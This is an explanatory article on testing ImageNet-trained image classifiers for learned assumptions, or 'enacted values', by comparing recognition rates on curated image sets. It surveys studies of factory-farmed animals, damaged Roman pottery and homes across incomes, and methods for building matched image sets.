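# Testing a vision model's implicit worldview with curated image sets

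## What is a classifier's worldview, and how can photographs test for it?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "hen" or "coffee mug". Its developers mostly care how often the label is right, but some researchers use the labels to look for assumptions the classifier may have learned. They gather two sets of photographs of one kind of thing, which differ in a property such as wear, dirt or being alive, and compare how often the classifier recognises the thing in each set. If it recognises new shoes far more often than worn ones, they ask whether it has learned an assumption about what a proper shoe looks like. This literature calls such an assumption a value and a set of them a worldview, though both are large words for a piece of software.

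### How a classifier gets its labels

Developers train a classifier on photographs that people have labelled. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019), an essay on the politics of such photographs, uses the example of apples and oranges. The training procedure finds statistical differences between thousands of labelled images of each fruit, and the model can then sort photographs it was not trained on.

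The model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn pixels into one score per class. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_k is the score for class k, the probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over every class j. The usual training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the class named by the human label. For a photograph labelled "hen", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives "hen" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "hen" a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty on one batch of photographs, then repeats this for many more batches. The network receives only pixels and class numbers during training, so nobody gives it a definition of a hen.

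Most of the classifiers in this line of research learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers at Princeton and Stanford first presented in 2009. By 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). People usually use "ImageNet" to mean a smaller version with 1,000 classes, which was used in an annual contest. Since 2012 that version's training set has contained 1,281,167 photographs, with 732 to 1,300 per class.

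The classes form a closed list. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, a reference page from a company that hosts datasets, numbers them from 0, which is the tench, a fish; "hen" is class 8 and "coffee mug" is class 504. There is no class for a broken mug and none for "something else". Since one of the 1,000 probabilities is always the largest, every photograph gets a label, even if it shows something that is not on the list. The list is also uneven. The contest's organisers included 120 breeds of dog to test fine distinctions, while hens of every breed share one class. A tester who wants an everyday category sometimes has to assemble it from several classes. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) reports a test of eight ImageNet classifiers on pictures that can pass for a duck or a rabbit, for which the researchers first had to pick the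 ImageNet classes that would count as each animal.

### Validation accuracy, top-1 and top-5

A network with millions of adjustable numbers can do well on its training photographs by, in effect, memorising them. The organisers therefore set aside another 50,000 photographs, 50 per class, as a validation set. A classifier's validation accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly, either across all classes or within a single class. Each photograph changes its class's accuracy by two percentage points. Overall accuracy still varies a good deal among current models. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) used 40 classifiers of deliberately varied strength from timm, a public library of trained image models. Their validation accuracies ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%.

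Two scoring rules are common. Top-1 counts an answer as correct only if the right label has the largest probability, while top-5 accepts the right label anywhere among the five most probable. ImageNet (2012) explains in the rules for that year's contest that the more lenient rule is useful because a photograph may show several objects while its official label names one. For example, suppose a photograph shows a mug next to a keyboard, and its official label is "coffee mug". A classifier whose first answer is "computer keyboard" has named a real object in the picture, but it is wrong under top-1. It is correct under top-5 if "coffee mug" is among its next four answers.

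*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes a test in which people judged the labels that ResNet-101, a widely used network, gave to the validation photographs. When a label counted as correct if at least four out of five people agreed with it, the top-1 error fell from 22.69% to 9.47%, so people accepted more than half of the answers that had been scored as mistakes. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that noisy and ambiguous labels make top-1 accuracy an insufficient measure of progress, and report that the best models pass 95% under newer label sets. A classifier that is marked wrong on a photograph may therefore still have identified the thing in it.

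Validation accuracy can also be high despite failures on kinds of images that are rare in the training data, because the validation photographs come from the same collection procedure. If that procedure yielded hardly any chipped mugs, a classifier could fail on every chipped mug and still have an excellent score for "coffee mug". Researchers build curated image sets to find such failures, in this case by collecting photographs of chipped mugs. The classifier's recognition rate is the share of images in such a set to which it gives the intended label.

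### Lines that nobody chose

People can leave open whether a mug is still a coffee mug when its rim is chipped, its handle is gone, or only its base is left. They may well disagree over whether a plucked hen on a butcher's slab is still a hen. A classifier has to output some label, and might well label the plucked hen "butcher shop, meat market" (class 467). Somewhere between the whole mug and a heap of shards, its largest probability passes from "coffee mug" to another class. Researchers call the place where this happens a decision boundary.

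These boundaries came from how the ImageNet team collected and checked photographs, not from a deliberate decision about where they should run. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the team sent each class's names to several image search engines, in English and in other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the results with a definition of the class and a Wikipedia link, and voted on whether each photograph contained the object. The team encouraged them to accept objects that were partly hidden, numerous or surrounded by clutter. The description includes no rule for objects that were broken, dirty or dead. Workers had to use their own judgement about a chipped mug, and the vote decided whether it counted.

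The team later checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five wrong labels. This impressive result means nearly every photograph filed under a class belongs there. But the check could not detect mugs that the search engines never returned or that the workers voted out.

*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), a critical history of ImageNet, emphasises this absence of rules for interpretation. It argues that the result was a very particular way of seeing the world, one that ties "trout" to fishing trophies and "lobsters" to dinner. If this is right, a classifier might easily recognise a dead lobster on a plate but struggle to recognise a dead hen, without any engineer having intended either result.

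Some evidence suggests that the photographs matter more here than the engineering. *ImageNet Suffers from Dichotomous Data Difficulty* compared models of many designs under controlled conditions and found that all of them ended up with similar decision boundaries. Of the validation photographs, 46.3% were trivial for the models and 11.3% were impossible, so only the remaining 42.4% accounted for differences between models. These were ordinary validation photographs, and models could differ more on photographs of chipped mugs, where the training photographs may offer less guidance.

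### From the dataset's worldview to the classifier's values

Critics applied the word "worldview" to datasets before they applied it to models. FlowingData's *dataset as worldview* (2020) quotes Hannah Davis, who works with machine learning: "A dataset is a worldview." Davis meant the worldview of the people who collect the images, those who label them and those who draw up the categories. Crawford and Paglen had already examined ImageNet for the values expressed in its overall taxonomy, its individual classes and its single labelled images. They found 2,833 subcategories of "person" in the full collection, including "Failure" and "Loser". The subcategory with the most pictures was "gal", followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer", and they saw the outlines of a worldview in this ranking. Denton and colleagues studied papers, talks and slides, and found in them an assumption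 that any person can tell at a glance what an image shows.

All of this concerns what people put into the dataset, and a model trained on it may or may not reproduce what they put in. The labels of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, for instance, do not include the offensive person categories. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) points out that the 1,000-class version has only three classes of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Luccioni and Crawford write only that biases *could* pass to models. Crawford and Paglen took a step towards finding out by training a model on the "person" categories alone and putting it online as ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photograph and get a label back. This demonstration made the often unpleasant labels visible, but it did not compare sets of photographs.

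*What Values Do ImageNet-trained Classifiers Enact?* (Penman, Babu and Raghunathan, 2024) introduced a test that compares a classifier's behaviour on pairs of image sets representing rival answers to a social question. It defines values as "actions that classifiers take that speak to open questions of significant social concern", such as what counts as nutritious or what it means to be modest. A classifier enacts a value when its behaviour can be read as favouring one answer to such a question. The term "enacted" describes a pattern of labels and does not imply that the classifier believes anything. In the same sense, a classifier's worldview is the pattern of answers it favours across many classes.

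Enacted values differ from social bias, which is unequal treatment of groups of people. VentureBeat's *Researchers show that computer vision algorithms pretrained on ImageNet exhibit multiple, distressing biases* gives an example of social bias from a University of Colorado, Boulder study of commercial systems, which were over 95% accurate for cisgender men and women but misidentified trans men as women 38% of the time. Few people would defend that, whereas enacted values, as Penman and colleagues stress, need not be morally loathsome. A classifier that recognises hens only while they are alive treats no group of people unequally. One could read it as reflecting the view that a hen is a creature and not food, a question on which many decent people disagree. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* defines "undesirable biases" as influential patterns, learned from data, that do not fit the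 values of the society in which the model operates. That definition can be applied only where the society agrees on the values in question.

If a classifier labels an intact, well-lit mug "hen", it is plainly wrong, and no party to any social dispute would defend the answer. Failing to recognize a chipped mug also counts as an error under top-1 scoring, but a single miss doesn't show whether the classifier is making an ordinary mistake or drawing a boundary that excludes damaged things. Only a pattern over many photographs could distinguish the two, and even then it is disputable whether the pattern amounts to a value.

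### The test in four steps

To run the test, one chooses a class and a property, gathers two sets of images of that class that differ in the property, compares how often the classifier recognizes the class in each set, and interprets the gap. The following example uses coffee mugs and invented numbers.

The class is 504, "coffee mug", and the varied property is whether the mug is chipped. This is a workable choice because the class is on the list, a chip is visible in a photograph, and people disagree about what to do with a chipped mug. Some drink from one for years while others throw it away the same day, and this disagreement connects to larger ones about waste and repair.

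The next step is to collect photographs, say 100 of intact mugs and 100 of chipped ones. People should agree that every object in both sets is a mug, or else a low recognition rate might be correct. The sets should also be alike in everything but the chips, which is hard to achieve. An alternative is to compare a photograph with an edited copy of itself. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that can edit one aspect of an image by written instruction and then check how the classifier's confidence score changes. Editing can leave the table and the lighting much as they were, but the chip is synthetic.

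Then the classifier runs on all 200 photographs. Suppose its top-1 label is "coffee mug" for 84 of the intact mugs and 61 of the chipped ones. The recognition rates are 84% and 61%, and the recognition gap is 23 percentage points.

The 23-point gap could come from how the mugs were photographed or from what the classifier counts as a mug. Sellers photograph new mugs on clean white backgrounds, and people photograph chipped ones in close-up to show the damage. Either habit could produce the whole gap by itself. The explanation that interests auditors of values is that being whole may be part of what makes something a mug for this classifier, so that its labels match the views of people who throw chipped mugs away. It also helps to check which labels the classifier gave in place of "coffee mug". "Coffeepot" would suggest ordinary confusion between similar objects. "Trash can" (class 412) would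 suggest that the classifier associates broken crockery with trash, but only if there is no trash can in the background of the photographs.

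## What have audits of this kind found?

Researchers have run tests much like the invented mug test with photographs of farm animals, Roman pots, family homes and a broad range of everyday ImageNet classes. The models often did far worse on one set of photographs than on another. Some researchers call this gap a value, some call it a bias, and some just report a fall in accuracy. The choice of word seems to depend more on what the photographs show than on how large the gap is.

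### Seven values in everyday classes

Penman and colleagues searched the most widely. They wrote their study for the 2020 conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency but posted it publicly only in 2024, so its classifiers presumably date from 2019 or earlier.

Researchers examined ImageNet's training and validation photographs and tested ImageNet-trained classifiers on their own photographs. They identified 118 categories whose decision boundaries bear on open social questions. If all of these belong to the standard list of 1,000 classes, that is about one class in eight, which is a lot for a list of mostly animals and everyday objects.

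An invented example shows how a label could relate to modesty, one of the subjects they name. ImageNet has a class for the abaya, a long loose robe that many Muslim women wear. A tester could collect two sets of abaya photographs, one in which the wearer also covers her hair and another in which she wears the robe open over jeans. If a classifier recognised the abayas in the first set much more often, its labels would be closer to a stricter idea of what the robe is for.

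The 118 categories are places where a classifier could favor one side. Penman and colleagues tested classifiers on rival image sets and concluded that classifiers enact at least seven values. This does not mean seven out of 118, because one value might show up in several categories and there may be more than seven values. They also report that performance does not simply follow the proportions of subgroups in the training set, so counting training photographs cannot replace running the test.

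Penman and colleagues add a method, which they call rhetorical, for working out how context affects the values a classifier enacts. For example, a classifier that often fails on worn shoes might miss a few pictures when someone searches a phone's photo album for "shoes". In a machine that sorts donations for a charity, the same failure could send wearable shoes to the dump, and it would look much more like a judgment about what is worth keeping.

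### Hens and pigs on two kinds of farm

Farm animals are a more concrete case, with gaps measured in percentage points. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) argue that AI systems absorb society's discrimination against animals, especially farmed ones. The philosopher Peter Singer, one of the four authors, has argued since the 1970s that animals' interests deserve equal consideration.

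The researchers first examined training photographs. In the large image collections ImageNet, COCO and Open Images, cows, pigs and chickens appear mostly in free-range settings, whereas the researchers cite figures showing that 99% of farmed birds live in factory farms. They partly blame this mismatch on "ag-gag" laws, which make it harder for journalists and activists to photograph the inside of such farms.

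ImageNet's "hog" class also consists mostly of free-range animals, but Hagendorff and colleagues found many photographs in it of dead pigs, pigs covered in blood and pigs being dismembered. A classifier trained on these images has had many chances to learn that a dead pig is still a "hog", but it may not have learned the same about dead hens. Results from comparing live with slaughtered animals may therefore not generalise from one species to another.

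Hagendorff and colleagues collected 400 photographs, 100 each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs. They chose pictures in which the animals were clearly visible and the main subject. They tested five models trained on ImageNet. Four of them, MobileNet, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, are convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns to recognize objects. The fifth, Vision Transformer, divides the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The researchers measured how often each model recognized the animal as "hen" or "hog". They call this rate accuracy, which by convention means top-1 accuracy.

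All five models did worse on the factory-farmed animals. The gap was between 21 and 46 percentage points for the four convolutional networks and smaller for Vision Transformer, which did best on both kinds of farm. This is a little surprising if the training photographs alone determine what a classifier recognises, because Vision Transformer was also trained on ImageNet. Model designs may differ more in performance on unusual photographs like these than on ordinary validation photographs.

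Hagendorff and colleagues also found that every model scored higher on the free-range sets than its base accuracy, which is its ordinary score on ImageNet. They attribute this to their own selection of photographs, since ImageNet's often show the animal small, half hidden or off to one side. Base accuracy is therefore a poor baseline here, and the free-range sets are a better one because the same people chose all the test photographs by the same rule.

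Free-range and factory-farm photographs differ in much besides the animals' living conditions. Free-range photographs have grass and daylight, while factory-farm photographs tend to have concrete, metal bars, artificial light and many more animals. Hagendorff and colleagues suspect that classifiers use meadows as a shortcut, meaning a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training photographs. A classifier that relies on grass would be less accurate in a shed even if it had learned nothing special about the hens there. The test can't distinguish this classifier from one that has learned what healthy hens look like and has trouble recognizing hens with missing feathers.

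The researchers conclude that, in their overall picture of farming, the models "learned to correctly perceive a myth, but not reality". The shortcut is consistent with that claim, since a model that associates farm animals with meadows has learned the myth through the background. The researchers expect the same problem in image search and in image generators trained on such collections, which would show buyers of meat and eggs farms that treat animals better than most do. The 400 photographs do not test this prediction. The researchers also point out that companies build recognition systems for factory farms and train them on photographs from there, so the practical failure is confined to general-purpose models.

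Is a model's failure to recognise a caged hen an enacted value? A farmer and an animal-rights activist disagree about keeping hens in cages, but they agree that the bird is a hen, so the failure is an error on either view. The social question comes later, when people ask how the error affects the public's idea of farming. The plucked hen on the butcher's slab is a different case, because people dispute the label itself.

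Hagendorff and colleagues accept that most of society approves of treating pigs differently from dogs, and that AI biases against farmed animals often reflect majority opinion accurately. They argue that developers should remove these biases anyway, because models should represent the world as it should be. The photographs are an exception because the training data makes farms look better than they are, so removing the bias would mean showing farms realistically.

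### A gap of similar size in broken pots

An archaeology study shows, somewhat incidentally, how large a gap can get when no social question is involved. In *Learning from scarce information*, Núñez Jareño, van Helden and colleagues (2021) wanted a classifier that could identify terra sigillata, a fine reddish-brown Roman tableware, from a single smartphone photograph. Their main problem was a shortage of pots. Many of the pots they had were broken, so they also tested how much damage affected the results.

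The team used 5,373 photographs of 162 nearly complete vessels from the Museum of London, in nine classes that correspond to standard vessel shapes. The largest class, Dr18, has 51 vessels, and the two smallest have eight each. The team photographed every vessel against the same light blue cloth, and a program cropped each picture around the pot. They marked a vessel as damaged if at least half of its circumference was in poor condition. Damaged and undamaged pots shared a backdrop, so this comparison avoids the grass-and-concrete problem.

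They took four networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on four vessels per class. They used two more vessels per class to decide when to stop training, and the rest for testing. With so few pots, the choice of training vessels could change the score considerably, so they repeated the whole procedure with 20 random divisions of the vessels. They kept all photographs of a vessel in the same group so that no network was tested on a pot it had already seen from another angle. They also weighted the results so that a vessel with 100 photographs counted no more than one with 14.

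The best network, Inception v3, did much worse on damaged pots. In class Dr18 it identified 48% of the damaged vessels and 70% of the undamaged ones. The figures for other classes are less reliable, because an average test set held about 31 damaged vessels in total and nearly half of them were Dr18. Class Dr35 had no damaged vessels. In Dr38 the network did better on damaged vessels, 79% to 75%, but these figures rest on about one vessel of each kind per test set. Weighting each class by its number of damaged vessels gives averages of 56% for damaged pots and 74% for undamaged ones.

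Núñez Jareño and colleagues then tried to improve the network by first training it on computer-generated pots. They made these by rotating published profile drawings into three-dimensional shapes, and broke them too by deleting random chunks. Accuracy rose for nearly every class, and they write that the extra training seems to lessen the effect of damage. The score on damaged pots did rise, from 56% to 67% by the same weighting, but the score on undamaged pots rose more, from 74% to 89%, so the gap grew from 18 to 22 points. An auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that the extra training had made the network more prejudiced, even though it scored better on both damaged and undamaged pots.

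Nobody reads a view about broken things into these numbers, and it would be hard to, because all nine classes are shapes of pot and the network cannot classify a damaged vessel as no longer a pot. It can only mistake one shape for another. The obvious explanation for these mistakes is that the classes differ in shape, and a large break removes part of the shape. The network also did worse on photographs taken from directly above, which fits this explanation because even an intact pot's profile is hard to see from that angle, though the team notes that the network had fewer such photographs to learn from.

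Missing information alone can produce a gap of around 20 points, about as large as the smallest of the four gaps for hens and pigs, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. Hagendorff and colleagues chose photographs in which the animals were clearly visible, so missing information is a weaker explanation for those gaps. It could explain a gap for chipped mugs if the handle is gone, since the handle is one of the main features that distinguish a mug from a bowl, but not if the rim is only nicked.

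### Rich and poor homes

The largest of these studies, *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024), compares homes across a range of incomes, from very poor to wealthy, instead of comparing two sets of images. It tested scene classifiers, which name the kind of place in a photograph rather than an object in it. The first collection was about 1,200 photographs from Dollar Street, a website where the nonprofit Gapminder shows how families around the world live. The photographs show bedrooms, bathrooms, kitchens and living rooms in 54 countries, with no people in them, and the families' monthly incomes range from $27 to $14,753.

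Greene and colleagues tested six networks, all trained to classify scenes on Places, a large collection of labelled scenes from the web that is used for scenes as ImageNet is for objects. They first compared the networks' accuracy on the Places test photographs with their accuracy on Dollar Street. The results for three of the networks were as follows.

| Network | Score | Places test set | Dollar Street | Gap in points | Chi-squared |
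|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Top-1 | 53% | 21% | 32 | 485.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Top-1 | 55% | 32% | 23 | 268.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Top-1 | 55% | 33% | 22 | 229.2 |
| AlexNet | Top-5 | 83% | 47% | 36 | 1094.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Top-5 | 85% | 59% | 26 | 627.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Top-5 | 85% | 62% | 23 | 508.3 |

At its benchmark accuracy of 53%, AlexNet would have labelled about 636 of 1,200 homes correctly, but it labelled only about 250 correctly. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts of right and wrong answers lie from the expected ones. By the usual 5% standard, a value above 3.84 is unlikely to arise by chance. The smallest value here is 229.2, so chance clearly does not explain the gap. The gap also remains under the top-5 rule.

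This comparison can't show that poverty is the cause, though, because Dollar Street's photographs, including those of rich homes, also differ from those in Places in who took them, with what camera and for what purpose. The comparison within Dollar Street is more informative. Greene and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether a network gets a photograph right from the family's income and the country's level on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The regression adjusts for differences in difficulty between photographs and in accuracy between networks. Accuracy rose with income, and it rose further with each step up in development. Together, the two factors accounted for 43% of the variation in top-1 results and 52% in top-5 results.

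Greene and colleagues also looked at which wrong labels the networks gave. They picked nine classes from the Places list that would be insulting descriptions of a home: burial chamber, catacomb, cemetery, jail cell, junkyard, landfill, mausoleum, ruin and slum. At least one of these was among the top five labels for 27% of the images. Poorer families' homes received them more often. Even with income taken into account, the odds of such a label were about 2.4 times as high in countries with "high" development as in those with "very high" development, and about 4.5 times as high in countries with "low" development.

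These labels are closer to being evidence of a view than a low score is. Mistaking a poor family's kitchen for a pantry is an ordinary error, but people dispute the meaning of "slum", and Greene and colleagues cite scholars who argue that the word itself marginalizes poor people. Greene's team nevertheless judges all nine words plainly wrong for a private home, so they describe the labels as bias and don't look for a rival answer that the networks might favour.

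Poor families may take worse photographs, and a dim picture of a bedroom is hard to label in any country. Greene and colleagues partly address this with a second collection of more than 100,000 pictures from Airbnb listings in 219 countries and regions. Hosts everywhere want their rooms to look inviting, so the pictures at least share a purpose. Most of these images had no reliable label, so the researchers labelled about 1,000 of them, from 12 countries, by hand.

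The pattern was far weaker but still present. The networks' accuracy fell with every step down in development, but development accounted for only 4% of the variation in top-1 results. For the full collection, the measure was the entropy of the network's probabilities, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which requires no correct labels. Entropy is zero if the network puts all its probability on one class, and it grows as the probability spreads over more classes. It is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy because high entropy had gone along with low accuracy on Dollar Street. Average entropy was 3.09 bits for the most developed countries and 3.23 for the least developed, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 8.5 and 9.4 classes.

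This result may be weaker because much of the Dollar Street gap came from how people took the photographs. The homes may also differ less, because a family that lives on $27 a month is unlikely to rent out a room on Airbnb, and a listing in a poor country may look much like one in a rich country. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the study can't determine how much each contributes. Greene and colleagues did find the same tendency within the United States, in nearly 800,000 Airbnb pictures covering every county. The networks were more accurate in richer counties, though the insulting labels were rare there, at 1.4%.

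Later kinds of model showed the pattern too. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that answers questions about images in words, named the room correctly in 43% of Dollar Street photographs from the least developed countries and 91% of those from the most developed. It used an insulting label at most 3% of the time in any group of countries, but gave general words such as "room" or "dwelling" in 37% of cases for the least developed countries and 5% for the most developed. Greene and colleagues suggest that the model may use general words when it is uncertain, or that OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving offence. On the hand-labelled Airbnb pictures from 12 countries, its accuracy ranged only from 79% to 82% across levels of development, and the trend was not statistically significant.

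They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a piece of text match, to compare each photograph with 20 positive words, such as "joy" and "freedom", and 20 negative ones, such as "grief" and "sickness". Photographs of richer homes matched the positive words more closely. Income and development explained only 16% of the variation, which is unsurprising because many of the words don't describe anything visible in a home. Still, this test doesn't depend on the model making mistakes. A classifier can fail on poor homes because they are unfamiliar to it, but unfamiliarity doesn't obviously explain why CLIP would match pictures of them more closely with "grief".

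### The four studies side by side

The table sets out what each study varied, what it used for comparison and what its authors concluded.

| Study | What varied | Compared with | Main result | The authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penman and colleagues | The answer to a social question that each rival set represents | The other rival set | Relevant decision boundaries in 118 categories | ImageNet classifiers enact at least seven values |
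| Hagendorff and colleagues | Factory farm or free range, for hens and pigs | The free-range set, and each model's base accuracy | Gaps of 21 to 46 points in four models and a smaller one in the fifth | Training photographs pass on a false picture of farming, a speciesist bias |
| Núñez Jareño and colleagues | Damage to at least half of a pot's circumference | Undamaged pots in the same class | For the largest class, 48% against 70% before the extra training and 60% against 90% after it | Severe damage lowers accuracy, and training on simulated pots helps |
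| Greene and colleagues | Family income and national development | The Places test set, and richer homes | Top-1 gaps of 22 to 32 points from the benchmark, with accuracy rising with income | Scene classifiers have a socioeconomic bias, and training data should be more inclusive |

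## How can two image sets be made to differ in one property only?

Photographs that are easy to collect tend to differ in many ways, as the free-range and factory-farm pictures did. Removing the unwanted differences usually leaves a tester with fewer pictures, or with pictures that look less like ordinary photographs.

Testers have built such sets by searching for existing photographs, photographing an object before and after a change, having a generative model make or edit the pictures, or rendering them from a 3D scene.

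### Searching the web

A web search is the cheapest method and needs no equipment. The tester searches for a phrase for each set, such as "coffee mug" and "chipped coffee mug", downloads the results, removes duplicates and pictures of the wrong thing, and asks people to confirm the rest. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes a large collection built in roughly this way. It contains photographs of things that often accompany a class, without the class itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. A program ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by how strongly each one activated the features that a trained network associates with the feeder, and two people had to agree on what the top-ranked ones showed. The final collection has 75 photographs for each of 100 such accompanying features.

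Searching for images holds the class and the property fixed, but background, lighting, viewpoint and camera still vary from picture to picture. Random differences would roughly even out over a large set, but these often vary along with the property. For example, shops photograph many intact mugs and hardly any chipped ones, so intact mugs are more likely to appear with the background and lighting of a shop photograph. Sometimes a search also fails to find the right class or property. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, so many of the photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues retrieved showed red flowers instead, and they had to search the photo-sharing site Flickr for "hummingbird feeder" by name.

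Web photographs have the advantage of resembling the images a classifier is used on. If it recognises a smaller share of chipped mugs than intact ones in photos posted online, it will probably do the same in someone's photo album, but the tester can't conclude that the chips are responsible.

### Photographing the same object twice

Saini, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted image generators to learn what cutting does to food. In *Chop & Learn*, they argue that generators trained on web photographs of objects in different states pick up details of the background instead, so they filmed the cutting themselves.

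Four cameras at fixed angles film a fruit or vegetable on a green chopping board in front of a green screen. The team marks one video frame that shows the food whole. A participant then walks up, cuts the food in one style and steps back, and the team marks another frame. The participant usually goes on to cut the same pieces more finely. Each change takes 1 minute 40 seconds on average. The collection has 112 of the 160 possible combinations of 20 foods and eight states (whole, peeled and six ways of slicing or dicing). It leaves out combinations that rarely occur in a kitchen, such as onion sticks, which fall apart.

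An auditor could use such pairs directly, since several of the foods, including bananas and lemons, are ImageNet classes. Both photographs show the same banana, with the same cameras and background, and the change is real. But the photographs can still differ in other ways. The pieces spread out over the board, so the food takes up a different part of the picture. The whole food is always photographed first, so anything that changes during a session, such as daylight or the wetness of the board, changes along with the property. The green screen also doesn't look like a real kitchen, though Saini and colleagues have begun digitally replacing it with other backgrounds.

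People may not recognise the objects in closely matched images. When Saini and colleagues showed people real photographs from the collection, participants identified the food correctly 73.6% of the time and the cut 84.0%. If people can't tell diced turnip from diced potato, a classifier's failure to do so is not evidence about its values.

Taking matched photographs mostly requires labour, plus the objects themselves. Some properties are impractical to vary for other reasons. For example, a team that wanted matched photographs of live and slaughtered hens would have to kill the hens, and a team that wanted new and worn shoes would have to wait for someone to wear them.

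### Generating or editing the pictures

A generative model can produce a picture of a chipped mug, or of a backpack in a wheat field, in seconds. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. It combined each of 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials by filling in templates such as "A [category] made of [material]". The class in the description served as the correct label. The generator sometimes produces the wrong thing, so people had to check the pictures, which probably took more effort than generating them. After a first round by graduate students, 679 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed 1,540 checking tasks, with 91% agreement.

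This method holds the wording fixed, but the images can still differ in other properties. The prompts "A backpack made of leather" and "A knitted backpack" produce two different backpacks, seen from different angles in different light. The generator also learned from existing photographs and may reproduce patterns in them, so a request for a chipped mug might also produce a rustic wooden table.

Editing a photograph keeps more of it the same than generating a new picture does. The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* can do both, and it uses both to test its hypotheses about which attribute a model relies on. Once it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes descriptions for two new sets of pictures, one with the attribute and one without, and an image generator produces the pictures. If the scores of the two sets are too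 close, the agent starts another round, and it usually stops after two to four rounds.

The agent keeps the attribute constant within each of these two final sets and deliberately varies everything else, in the hope that the other differences will cancel out. This is a reasonable alternative to matching the sets picture by picture, provided that the generator doesn't consistently pair the attribute with a second feature.

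To test the agent's conclusions, its developers built 130 models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector whose score falls when there is no beach. The agent's descriptions predicted how these models behaved better than descriptions from agents that did not check their own conclusions. When applied to widely used models, the agent found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, which finds objects in street scenes for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

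The agent did less well when a model had two alternative cues. In five extra models, either of two attributes was enough for a high score, and the agent found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding one. A human auditor can easily make the same mistake with a recognition gap by stopping after finding that background explains some of it. The developers also warn that poor images of rare things can mislead the agent, and that its underlying language model may bias it towards expected explanations.

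### Rendering a 3D scene

In a rendered scene, the tester sets every property by number, so nothing varies unless the tester or the software changes it. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes software for this. The user supplies 3D models of objects and a set of surroundings, and chooses what may vary, such as the angle, the distance or the surface texture. The program then renders many combinations, runs the classifier on each and logs the answers, so the user can see which settings cause failures.

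One of their objects was a coffee mug, and ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier, did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they guessed that the empty interior was the problem and wrote an extension that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The guess was at least partly right, since the classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. As water or milk replaced the coffee, its predictions shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". The label stayed the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. One person did all this in less than a day, which would be hard to do that quickly with real mugs and a camera.

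The main worry about rendering is realism. Leclerc and colleagues tested it by rebuilding rendered scenes in a real studio. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, placed the real object in the same position using a phone app, and photographed it. The classifier was right on both versions or wrong on both in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement tended to be higher for the mug, the bowl and the sandal than for metal objects such as the hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

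A classifier can also fail to recognise a rendering for reasons unrelated to the property. With the objects on a plain white background and in an easy pose, ResNet-18 recognised the rendered mug only 13.4% of the time and the rendered lemon every time. It recognised 42% of the mugs in ImageNet's validation set. A chip could therefore lower the rendered mug's recognition rate by at most 13.4 points. Because there was only one 3D mug, the results may also partly reflect its design. A better test would need dozens of 3D mugs, each with a chip modelled by hand, and buying real mugs may then be cheaper.

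### Differences that can produce a gap by themselves

Some confounds are likely to remain whichever method the tester uses. The tester can check for most of them fairly simply by removing the suspected difference, or adding it to both sets, and running the classifier again.

Background is the best-known unintended difference between image sets, and its effect depends heavily on the object's class. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* reports a test in which classifiers chose among eight labels for objects cut from photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. Accuracy for airplanes was 51 percentage points lower on buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower on clouds. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points. An auditor therefore can't correct for background by subtracting the same amount for every class.

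Leclerc and colleagues placed their mug in 408 surroundings and found that accuracy was highest in skies, fields and mountains, and lowest indoors and in cities, even though that is where people keep mugs. Clutter is probably the reason, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. Sellers' white backgrounds would therefore raise accuracy for intact mugs relative to chipped ones photographed in busy kitchens.

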